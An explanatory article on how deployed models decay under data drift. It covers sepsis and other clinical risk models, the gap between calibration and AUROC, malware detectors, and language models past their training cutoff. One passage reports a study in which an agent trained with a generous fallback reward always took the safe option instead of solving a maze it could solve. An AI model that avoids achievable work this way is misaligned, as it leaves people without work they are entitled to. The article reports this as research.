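# Keeping AI models reliable as the world changes after deployment

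## What drift is and what graceful degradation requires

A machine learning model learns patterns from data collected up to some date, and people then use it on later data. Drift is change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. It affects both small statistical models, such as the risk scores hospitals use to identify patients likely to deteriorate, and the large language models behind chatbots. Most models stay fixed after release, so they do not adjust to changes in the world until someone retrains or corrects them.

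In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The university had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the week that began three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week that began three weeks after it. Alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The 43% is a total for all 24 hospitals and the shutdown was Michigan's, but Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025),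 in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, describe the two as one event in which the 43% rise led to the shutdown.

The reason for the rise in alerts is less clear. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues point instead to cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. That would explain why a higher share of patients had alerts, but not why the total rose, because sending healthy patients home adds no alerts. The extra 410 a day must have come from patients who were new or had become sicker. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so nobody can tell from these counts how many of the alerts were wrong. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, since many hospitals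 built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection.

### Kinds of drift

The two explanations describe different kinds of drift, and a little notation separates them. Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the distribution of answers for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know, sorts drift by which factor changes.

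In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. A dictation app that gains many elderly users receives recordings of new voices, but the correct transcript of any given recording stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, more people have influenza in January than in July, but its symptoms are the same in both months. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input has a different right answer. The same flat sells for more than it did five years ago, and the question "Who is the prime minister?" may have a new answer after an election. For the sepsis model, sicker patients on the wards are a covariate shift, and a fever that no longer indicates a bacterial infection is concept drift.

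The kinds of drift overlap. Suppose that fever with a cough occurs in 80% of people with influenza and 10% of people without it. When 5% of patients have influenza, a patient with those symptoms has about a 30% chance of having it. When 20% of patients have influenza, that chance rises to about 67%. Changing only P(Y), the share of patients with influenza, more than doubles the correct probability for the same patient. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that the kinds rarely occur alone in practice.

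Usage varies too. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y) and "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X). They also note that a monitor can detect a change in P(X) from the inputs alone, but typically needs the true answers to detect a change in P(Y|X).

Drift also differs in its timing. Sudden drift happens at once, as when a hospital switches to a new system of diagnosis codes overnight. Gradual drift takes longer, either because old and new conditions coexist for a while, as when wards adopt a new blood test one by one, or because a single condition changes steadily, as prices do under inflation. Seasonal drift recurs, so data from last winter may be a better guide to this winter than data from last month. Finlayson and colleagues suggest retraining models to account for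 the seasons, or using separate models at different times of year. Davis and colleagues took a simpler approach, adding the month of the operation as an input to a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery.

Much drift does no damage. Drift is harmful when it raises a model's error by more than a tolerance set in advance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. When two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage, to a more sensitive version, the researchers' detector found no shift. But after doctors at another hospital changed how often they ordered BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure, the model became much worse at ranking patients with nervous-system diseases by their risk of death.

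Whether drift does harm depends on the model as well as the data. For *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues ran four standard types of model on data from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather stations. Some models kept nearly the same error for several years while their data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. The researchers conclude that data drift alone does not justify retraining.

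### Discrimination and calibration

A model that outputs probabilities can have poor discrimination, poor calibration, or both. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% have the event.

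The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. It can therefore stay high while the probabilities are badly off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. On 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, it had an AUROC of 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

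Miscalibration matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British scores for the risk of cardiovascular disease. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated score, with an AUROC of 0.771, selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The other has a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimates risk and selects 206.

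A model that ranks patients well can still produce too many alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 in four US health systems, but a low proportion of its alerts were correct and the alert burden was high.

Two numbers summarise how far a model's probabilities are off. Both use the log-odds scale, on which a probability p becomes ln(p/(1−p)): 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. Analysts compare the stated probabilities with what happened and fit a straight line, in the form that *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives:

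log-odds(true) = a + b × log-odds(stated)

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration intercept a of 0 and a calibration slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted probabilities are too extreme (too near 0% and 100%), and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. A negative intercept indicates the predicted risks are too high, and a positive one indicates they are too low.

A hypothetical model has drifted to a calibration slope of 0.7 and an intercept of −0.4. When it predicts 80%, which is 1.39 in log-odds, the actual log-odds are 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.4 = 0.57, or a probability of about 64%.

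| Stated probability | True frequency |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 84% |
| 80% | about 64% |
| 50% | about 40% |
| 20% | about 20% |
| 5% | about 8% |

The model overstates high risks and slightly understates very low ones. The line slopes upwards, so the cases keep the same order in both columns and the AUROC does not change. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would miss this, even though a rule such as "act above 50%" would now flag patients whose true risk is 40%.

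Published intercepts are not always comparable because they can be fitted in two ways. Van Calster and colleagues hold the slope at 1 when they fit the intercept, which then measures how much the model over- or understates risk across all patients. When the intercept and slope are fitted together, as in the example, the intercept measures the error where the model predicts 50%. The two intercepts agree in the influenza example because the rise in prevalence from 5% to 20% adds 1.56 to every patient's correct log-odds, whatever the symptoms, and leaves the slope at 1. This uniform change in log-odds is characteristic of a pure label shift.

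### Training cutoff, retrieval and label delay

A language model's training data end at a date called the training cutoff. The more time has passed since then, the more of the facts the model learned have changed. The model may still answer fluently about a law that parliament has since repealed, because nothing in the question shows that the answer is out of date.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one remedy. A search system fetches documents when the user asks a question, and the language model answers from them, so new facts can reach the user without retraining. But the document collection can contain outdated information. If it holds both this year's tax rules and those from three years ago, the search may return the old ones.

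Label delay is the wait between a prediction and the true outcome that shows whether it was right. A model that predicts death within 30 days of surgery has a delay of up to 30 days. Davis and colleagues, whose data ran to the end of 2023, had to leave out operations from the last three months to allow time for outcomes to occur. For many uses the outcome never arrives. Few people, for example, report whether a chatbot's answer was correct. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of reliable true answers among the main barriers to monitoring.

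### Graceful degradation

In engineering, graceful degradation means that a system loses function gradually instead of collapsing. The term has no settled definition for AI models. Under NIST's risk management framework, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Overview*, resilient systems should "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". In *TrustMix* (2026), a method that adds a correction to a finished model, the term means that predictions move towards a chosen fallback as inputs become less like the training data. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) is about teaching a model to take a safe option when it is uncertain. A working definition can combine these ideas: a model degrades gracefully if its accuracy falls slowly, its confidence falls along with its accuracy, and the cases it can no longer handle go to a safe fallback.

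When a model loses accuracy slowly, there is more time to detect the loss and respond. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, a model that fails within a week has failed before anyone can measure it. However, models that decline slowly may be less accurate at first. Holzinger and Colletti compared many types of neural network on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts spanning years or decades. The networks that were most accurate on data from their own period relied on features that changed most over time, and they declined fastest. Networks that reused general-purpose representations from earlier, broader training started with lower accuracy and declined more steadily.

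Ensuring that a model's confidence falls is harder for some kinds of drift than for others. *TrustMix* measures how far an input is from the training data, and larger distances were associated with worse predictions on the tasks it tested. Because this measure depends only on the input, it can respond to an unfamiliar voice or an unusual patient, but not to a change in the correct answer to the question about the prime minister, which is worded the same before and after the election. Under pure concept drift, a model can therefore be confident and wrong on familiar inputs.

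Knowing that a case is unfamiliar does not tell anyone what to predict for it, so a system needs a fallback. This may be a general average, a person who takes over, an answer that states the model's cutoff date and declines to go further, or a simpler model. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) argues for backup models that never use the failed data source, because the failure cannot affect them, whereas it is hard to predict how much worse a main model that relies on that source will perform.

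If the reward for using a fallback is too high, an agent may choose the fallback even when it could do the task. In one experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, an agent could either solve a maze or walk to an easily reached safe square for a smaller reward. When that smaller reward was 0.4, two standard training methods produced an agent that always went to the safe square. At 0.1, one of those methods drove use of the safe square towards zero. The paper's own method, Graceful RL, was much less sensitive to the size of the reward.

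Average error alone does not distinguish a model that degrades gracefully from a dangerous one. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. Model A states 90% confidence every time. Model B states 95% confidence on 700 cases, of which 35 are wrong, and 45% on the other 300, of which 165 are wrong. If a clinic sends every case below 60% confidence to a doctor, it sends 300 of model B's cases, and 35 errors remain among the rest. It sends none of model A's cases, so all 200 errors remain. Recalibrating model A to a constant 80% would make its confidence match its accuracy, but the clinic still couldn't use that confidence to choose which cases to check.

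Averages can hide a similar problem in real models. Vela and colleagues found models whose typical error stayed reasonably low while the gap between their better and worse results widened with age. The drawback of model B's signal is that the doctor must review 135 cases that the model got right. But if drift makes more cases unfamiliar and model B's confidence falls in response, the doctor immediately gets more cases to review, weeks before the first outcomes arrive.

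## How predictive models have decayed in use

### Simulated ageing in four industries

Vela and colleagues were among the first to measure decay across several industries, and they found that drifting data did not always harm a model. Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the share prices of 11 companies, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They ran a linear model, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset, for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset. Every model predicted a number, such as the next day's temperature.

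Nobody had used these models in practice. The researchers simulated deployment: they picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a randomly chosen later time. They ran 20,000 of these simulations and compared the mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) at the two times:

relative error = error at the later time / error at the time of training

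A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled.

As the models aged, their relative error often rose gradually and occasionally fell back. In other cases it stayed near 1 for a long time and then rose sharply. Errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waits rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, although the delays themselves showed no seasonal pattern. On the weather data, a neural network trained on three months of records had larger seasonal swings in error and higher peaks than the same network trained on a full year.

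People often cite this paper for the claim that 91% of models degrade. The researchers saw degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs, or about 116. These results are not independent, because 104 of the 128 pairs involve airports or share prices. The paper also sets no minimum rise in error for a pair to count, so the figure doesn't show how large or how fast the loss was. Nor does it measure calibration, because none of the models output probabilities. On the other hand, the researchers left out datasets in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly, which can happen in real deployments.

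Vela and colleagues call ageing a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not entirely explain. This is true in that the same drift can ruin one model without harming another. But the expected error of a fixed model depends only on the model and on P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so a lasting rise in error requires some change in P(X,Y), even if nobody notices it in the data.

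### Four clinical systems in daily use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D uses CT and MR scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions.

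| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before release | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, decay appeared in calibration before it appeared in AUROC. System A's AUROC fell by 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.05) to 0.88 (0.82 to 0.94). System D's AUROC, by contrast, fell by 0.07, more than any other system's, while its calibration slope held up best.

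The calibration intercepts fell too, from about 0 to −0.36 in System A and −0.41 in System B. The implications for patients depend on how Kopanitsa fitted the intercepts. If the slope and intercept were fitted together, System B ended up very close to the hypothetical model in the earlier table, overstating risks above about 21% and understating lower ones. Most patients were probably in the lower range, since only about 7% had sepsis. If Kopanitsa held the slope at 1 instead, the same intercept means System B overstated risk overall.

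Kopanitsa also examined which changes accompanied the fall in calibration slope, using regression coefficients on a common scale. A more negative coefficient means that a rise in the indicator was more strongly associated with a falling slope. The coefficients for missing inputs were −0.42 in System A, −0.38 in B, −0.24 in C and −0.21 in D. Data delays also had clearly negative coefficients in every system except C. The coefficients for patient demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and none was distinguishable from zero. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out each in turn, the operational indicators explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation, and the population indicators explained an extra 5% to 7%.

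The inputs missing in Systems A and B were mostly time-sensitive: recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and notes that depended on staff finishing a task. A model that relies on the latest blood pressure may score the same patient differently if the reading has not yet arrived. Gaps and delays are also visible at the moment of prediction, while outcomes took one to three days to arrive for System A and two to eight weeks for System C.

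The study has a single author, and all four systems belong to one organisation. Kopanitsa does not name the systems, and access to the data is restricted, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. Each system has at most about two dozen monthly data points. Over such a period, any two quantities that change steadily will appear related, whether or not one causes the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis includes a term for time, which reduces this problem, but the results remain associations.

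The predictions may also have changed the outcomes. If ward staff respond to a high score from System A and prevent a transfer to intensive care, the score will look too high afterwards. Kopanitsa acknowledges this effect but did not model it. The effect would lower the intercept, and all four intercepts fell.

### Models that kept their ranking for years

Some models rank cases well for much longer. Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, trained a model on the 2016 round of a large US health survey and tested it, unchanged, on four later rounds up to 2024. The model uses 19 facts about a person, such as age, income and smoking, to estimate the probability that they have lost six or more teeth. Its AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850 over the eight years. But the ratio of observed to expected cases, which is 1 when the average predicted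 risk is right, fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

Most of that error came from a fall in severe tooth loss, from 20.2% of respondents in 2016 to 16.3% in 2024. A ratio of 0.79 implies that the model still predicted an average of about 20.7% in 2024, close to the old rate. On the log-odds scale, prevalence fell by 0.26, while the predictions needed to be lowered by 0.36. A pure label shift would therefore account for roughly 70% of the correction, and the rest must come from changes in how the inputs relate to tooth loss. In a new model trained on 2024 data, the effects of smoking and income did differ from those in the 2016 model, though the researchers treat the income result as exploratory.

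One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, even improved, from 0.0936 to 0.0896. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Rarer outcomes tend to produce lower scores, so the decline in tooth loss masked the loss of calibration.

Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, measured how the age of training data affects a model that predicts death among intensive-care patients in Hong Kong's public hospitals. They trained ten versions, each on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017, and tested all of them on data from 2018. The 2017 version reached an AUROC of 0.878, and the best, from 2013, reached 0.881. The 2008 version still reached 0.852, so training on data nine years older lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03.

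That result covers only ranking, because Zhao and colleagues did not report how calibration changed with the age of the training data. They also excluded 33,251 of the 140,904 admissions because of missing values. In Kopanitsa's Systems A and B, decay correlated most strongly with missing inputs, so the Hong Kong test may understate how much a model would decay on a ward.

Hong Kong's hospitals have used APACHE IV, an American system for predicting deaths in intensive care, since 2007. Zhao and colleagues found that it ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but overestimated their mortality. They attribute this poor calibration to advances in care, although the American score may never have been well calibrated for Hong Kong.

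### Malware detectors and deliberate drift

Malware writers deliberately change their programs to avoid detection. They disguise code, substitute one system call for another, or alter the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes this adaptation as the most significant cause of drift in Android malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. At least 30 days later, enough of the products detected each file for the researchers to label it malicious.

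For years, flawed tests hid how fast malware detectors decay. Researchers split apps from all years at random into training and test sets, so a detector could train on one member of a malware family and be tested on close relatives, often older ones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and most of its alarms are correct. With random splits, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

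Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test. All training apps must predate all test apps, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware, about 10% for Android. They also introduced a summary measure called area under time (AUT), which averages a detector's score over the test period. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, then

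AUT = 1/(N−1) × the sum of [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2 for k = 1 to N−1

Over 24 months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN had one of 0.58, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. Which detector is better therefore depends partly on how long it must run without retraining.

Newer datasets allow much longer tests. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025. One detector missed about 2% of the malware from its training period, 51% of the malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the malware from 2018 to 2025. Its false alarms did not increase. F1 scores declined unevenly, falling sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering from 2019 to 2022, and falling again in 2024. Some of this unevenness may be an artefact, since the dataset has relatively little malware from 2017 and 2024, and a lower share of malware reduces F1 even if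 the detector works as before. The share of malware in the dataset does not affect the proportion of malware that the detector misses.

Malware detectors can also keep much of their ability to rank apps after their decisions have become poor. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013 alone. One had an F1 of 91.6% on apps from 2014 and 35.7% on apps from 2018 to 2025, while its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.840. It still tended to give malware higher scores than harmless apps, but its decision threshold no longer separated them well. Regular retraining slowed the decline. A method that obtained labels for 400 selected apps every month and retrained on them had an F1 of 70.5% on the apps from 2018 to 2025. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study by Pendlebury and colleagues, likewise reports that retrained detectors may not perform consistently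 over time.

Deliberate evasion is only part of the cause. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps changed more than malware in some respects, probably because Android and its programming tools were developing. Haque and colleagues had suggested the opposite, explaining the low rate of false alarms by harmless apps behaving more consistently. Both accounts can be true if a detector mainly responds to known signs of malware. New harmless apps and new malware would both lack those signs, so both would pass.

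The measured speed of decay also depends on how researchers collect the apps. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two datasets that cover the same years and follow the rules of Pendlebury and colleagues. Five detectors scored consistently higher on one of them. New malware families steadily replaced old ones in the harder dataset, but there was no clear trend of this kind in the easier one. The easier dataset also counted an app as malware only if 15 antivirus products flagged it, compared with four for the harder one. The stricter threshold may have favoured malware that is easy to recognise. Chow and colleagues also warn of "temporal luck", in which a single choice of training and test period happens to make a detector look better than it is.

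Malware detectors may decay more slowly if they observe what an app does when it runs and need no training on labelled apps. *Moirae* (2026) describes such a system, whose accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021. Over the same years, the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. By 2021, however, Moirae missed about 23% of malware, since some malicious code runs only under particular conditions. The comparison would also be unfair if Moirae's pretrained models learned from data collected after 2021, because training data should predate the apps used for testing.

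### What sets the rate of decay

How easily the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome can change is a better guide to its decay than the model's age alone. The Hong Kong model lost less than 0.03 of AUROC for nine extra years of age, while System D lost 0.07 in two years or less. The Hong Kong model's most influential inputs were the patient's age, level of consciousness and urine output, whose connection with death changes slowly. Kopanitsa's systems depended on when staff recorded data and when results arrived, and a hospital can change its routines or software in a day. Malware detectors decayed most, and they rely on features that attackers can rewrite.

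This explanation fits the cases, but it rests on comparisons between studies that used different models and measures. Nobody has tested it by applying one method to all three kinds of input. Vela and colleagues also show that the type of model and the length of its training history can change the rate of decay, even on the same data.

### Why ranking often outlasts calibration

Suppose that drift changes each patient's true log-odds by c + d, where c is the same for everyone and d varies between patients. Both parts damage calibration, but only d can change the order of two patients, and only if it moves one past the other. For example, two patients with risks of 5% and 30% have log-odds of −2.94 and −0.85. A new treatment that halves everyone's odds lowers both by 0.69, so the old model overstates both risks but still ranks the patients correctly. To reverse their order, drift would have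 to raise the first patient's log-odds by 2.1 relative to the second's.

Falling disease rates and better treatment often shift most patients' risk in the same direction, so c is large and d is small, as with the tooth-loss model. New malware is the opposite case. Its true probability of being malicious is high, but it may have few of the features a detector learned to associate with malice, so it scores lower than many harmless apps.

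The AUROC can also appear stable because it responds weakly to damage. Suppose that inputs become less reliable, so that a model's stated log-odds equal the correct value plus random noise. Assume also that the correct log-odds follow bell curves of equal width among patients with and without the event. If the noise lowers the calibration slope from 1 to b, then

new AUROC = Φ(√b × Φ⁻¹(old AUROC))

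where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Applying this formula to Kopanitsa's four systems, with b as the later slope, gives a striking match for three of them.

| System | Later slope | AUROC from the formula | AUROC observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Ranking and calibration may therefore have decayed together from a single cause in Systems A, B and C, even though calibration seemed to fail first. Noise that lowers System A's calibration slope to 0.88, its value in the first six months, lowers the AUROC by only about 0.015, which is too little to distinguish from chance in Kopanitsa's data. Out-of-date readings could produce such noise.

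System D lost more ranking ability than its slope indicated. This could happen if some information disappeared and the system filled the gaps with average values, which make predictions less extreme and help keep the slope near 1. Kopanitsa found incomplete imaging features among the missing inputs, and the fall in System D's slope was most closely associated with changes in which inputs were available. A hospital with a system like this would need to track both the AUROC and the slope, because the slope alone would understate the damage.

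## How language models age and how to test for it before release

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, so the simplest test of ageing is whether the model predicts new text less well than old text. The usual measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, ran this test on models that are tiny by current standards. They trained one with 287 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) on text that ended in September 2017, and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. Because some months' articles are harder for any model to predict, they also trained a control model on the same amount of text, including other articles from 2018 and 2019, and tested both models on the same articles.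 On their largest news collection, the first model's perplexity was 21.3, 16% higher than the control's 18.4. The difference was 6% on a smaller news collection and 8% on abstracts of scientific papers. In all three collections, the difference grew as the test articles became more recent.

Predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. For 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article, but 76 the second time if the first mention was still within the text the model could use. The model could then copy the word without having learned it in training.

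Question answering showed the same contrast. Models that had to name the government officials of 2019 from memory were much less accurate if their training data ended years earlier. But when each question came with a news article containing the answer, a model trained on text to the end of 2008 did as well on questions from 2009 as one trained on text to the end of 2009.

A larger model did not age more slowly. Increasing the model's size to 448 million parameters improved perplexity by 5.5%, but the gap to the control grew at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller, up-to-date model outperformed the larger, older one. Much newer models show a similar pattern in *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests writing code for particular versions of software libraries. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 scored differently, but their scores fell at almost the same rate with newer library versions.

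### Excess loss

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how models age year by year. They took three large collections of web text, which begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025, and trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection. They trained every model on the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then tested it on text from every year.

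Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If L(s,t) is the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, then

excess loss = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The second term serves the same purpose as the control model in the 2021 study. If text from 2022 is unusually hard to predict, both terms rise, and subtracting one from the other largely removes the effect. For example, if a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 3.30 on text from 2022, and a model trained on text from 2022 has a loss of 3.15, the excess loss is 0.15, which means the older model's perplexity is about 16% higher.

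Thomas and colleagues found that excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years. It grew faster when a model trained on earlier text was tested on later text than in the reverse case.

A simplified calculation shows how both results can arise. Imagine a model that has learned exactly how often each word occurs in its training year and ignores context. Its excess loss is then

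the sum over all words of p_t × ln(p_t / p_s)

where p_t is a word's frequency in the test year and p_s its frequency in the training year. This sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two years are identical and tends to grow as new names, topics and habits of writing accumulate.

The sum changes if the earlier and later periods are swapped. Suppose that a word rises from one in a million words to one in 10,000, while all other words keep their relative frequencies. The earlier model's excess loss on later text is about 0.00036, and the later model's on earlier text is about 0.00009, roughly a quarter as much. If a word instead became rarer by the same amount, the later model would have the larger excess loss. But old words seldom become as rare as new words were before they came into use, since people in 2022 still wrote about the events of 2015. This explanation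 is an inference from the formula. Thomas and colleagues attribute the asymmetry only to the direction of time.

Excess loss measures change in the collected text, which can differ from change in the world. All three collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that expanded its coverage in 2017. The number of websites doubled in one collection that year and tripled in the other two. Signs of AI-written text also rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Each of these models was trained on text from a single year, but commercial models are trained on text from many years, so a missing year may affect them less.

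### Scores can change before the cutoff

A model that predicts new text less well may still perform well on practical tasks. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tested finished models on tasks with material sorted by date, including questions about biomedicine, patents, court decisions and security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on newer material in StreamingQA, which asks about news from 2007 to 2020 and requires answers from memory. But it did worse on newer material in SCIDOCA, in which a model must identify the paper that belongs at a missing citation.

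Crossing the training cutoff does not by itself explain either trend. All the StreamingQA articles appeared years before GPT-5.6's training data ended, so the model may have improved because the web contains more text about recent events. In SCIDOCA, the model chooses among the papers cited elsewhere in the same article, so if reference lists have grown longer, the task has become harder regardless of what the model knows.

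Other tests show that models know less about recent years, even those before the training cutoff. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models answered historical or timeless French trivia questions better than questions about the 2000s to the 2020s, though the gap was smaller for several larger models. The paper suggests that training data may cover recent news and media events less consistently. The trivia results conflict with GPT-5.6's result on StreamingQA, so whether a model knows more or less about recent years seems to depend on the subject and the model.

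*LibEvoBench* tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on library versions that were all released before the models' training cutoffs. The models still did worse on the changing parts of the libraries than on the stable parts, and the gap grew towards the newest versions. For models whose cutoffs fell within the range of versions, scores on the changing parts dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. The paper's explanation is that programmers had written less code for the newer versions by the time of training. A library released a month before the cutoff may be in the training data with hardly any examples of its use. A developer who tests only material from after the cutoff would miss this weakness.

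### When the users change

Even if no facts change, users may start to ask for different things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using 479,000 English conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Their framework, LENS, covers 192 settings in which the training prompts differ from the test prompts. The prompts come from different times in 64 settings, different groups of users in 56, and different places in 72. They fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 sets of conversations, producing 81 models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

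The main result is an average loss rate of 73%. For each test prompt, a model fine-tuned on mismatched conversations and a model fine-tuned on matching ones both wrote a response, and GPT-4o judged which was better. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model could lose 73% of them by a narrow margin each time and still give useful answers.

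The average also combines three very different results:

| What differs | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

If 16% of contests are ties, two equally good models would each win 42%. A loss rate of 44% is therefore close to parity, although losses tended to become more common as the lag grew. The other two rows account for most of the 73%, and they concern the effect of a new group of users rather than the model's age.

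The design of the tests partly explains the contrast. In the tests over time, both models trained on conversations from the earliest months, and the matching model also trained on later ones. In the other tests, the two models trained on conversations from entirely separate groups or places. The amount of change in the prompts does not explain the contrast. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different times, scoring 0.61 and 0.54 respectively on MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two sets of texts on which 1 means very similar. Yet the loss rate between user groups was twice as high.

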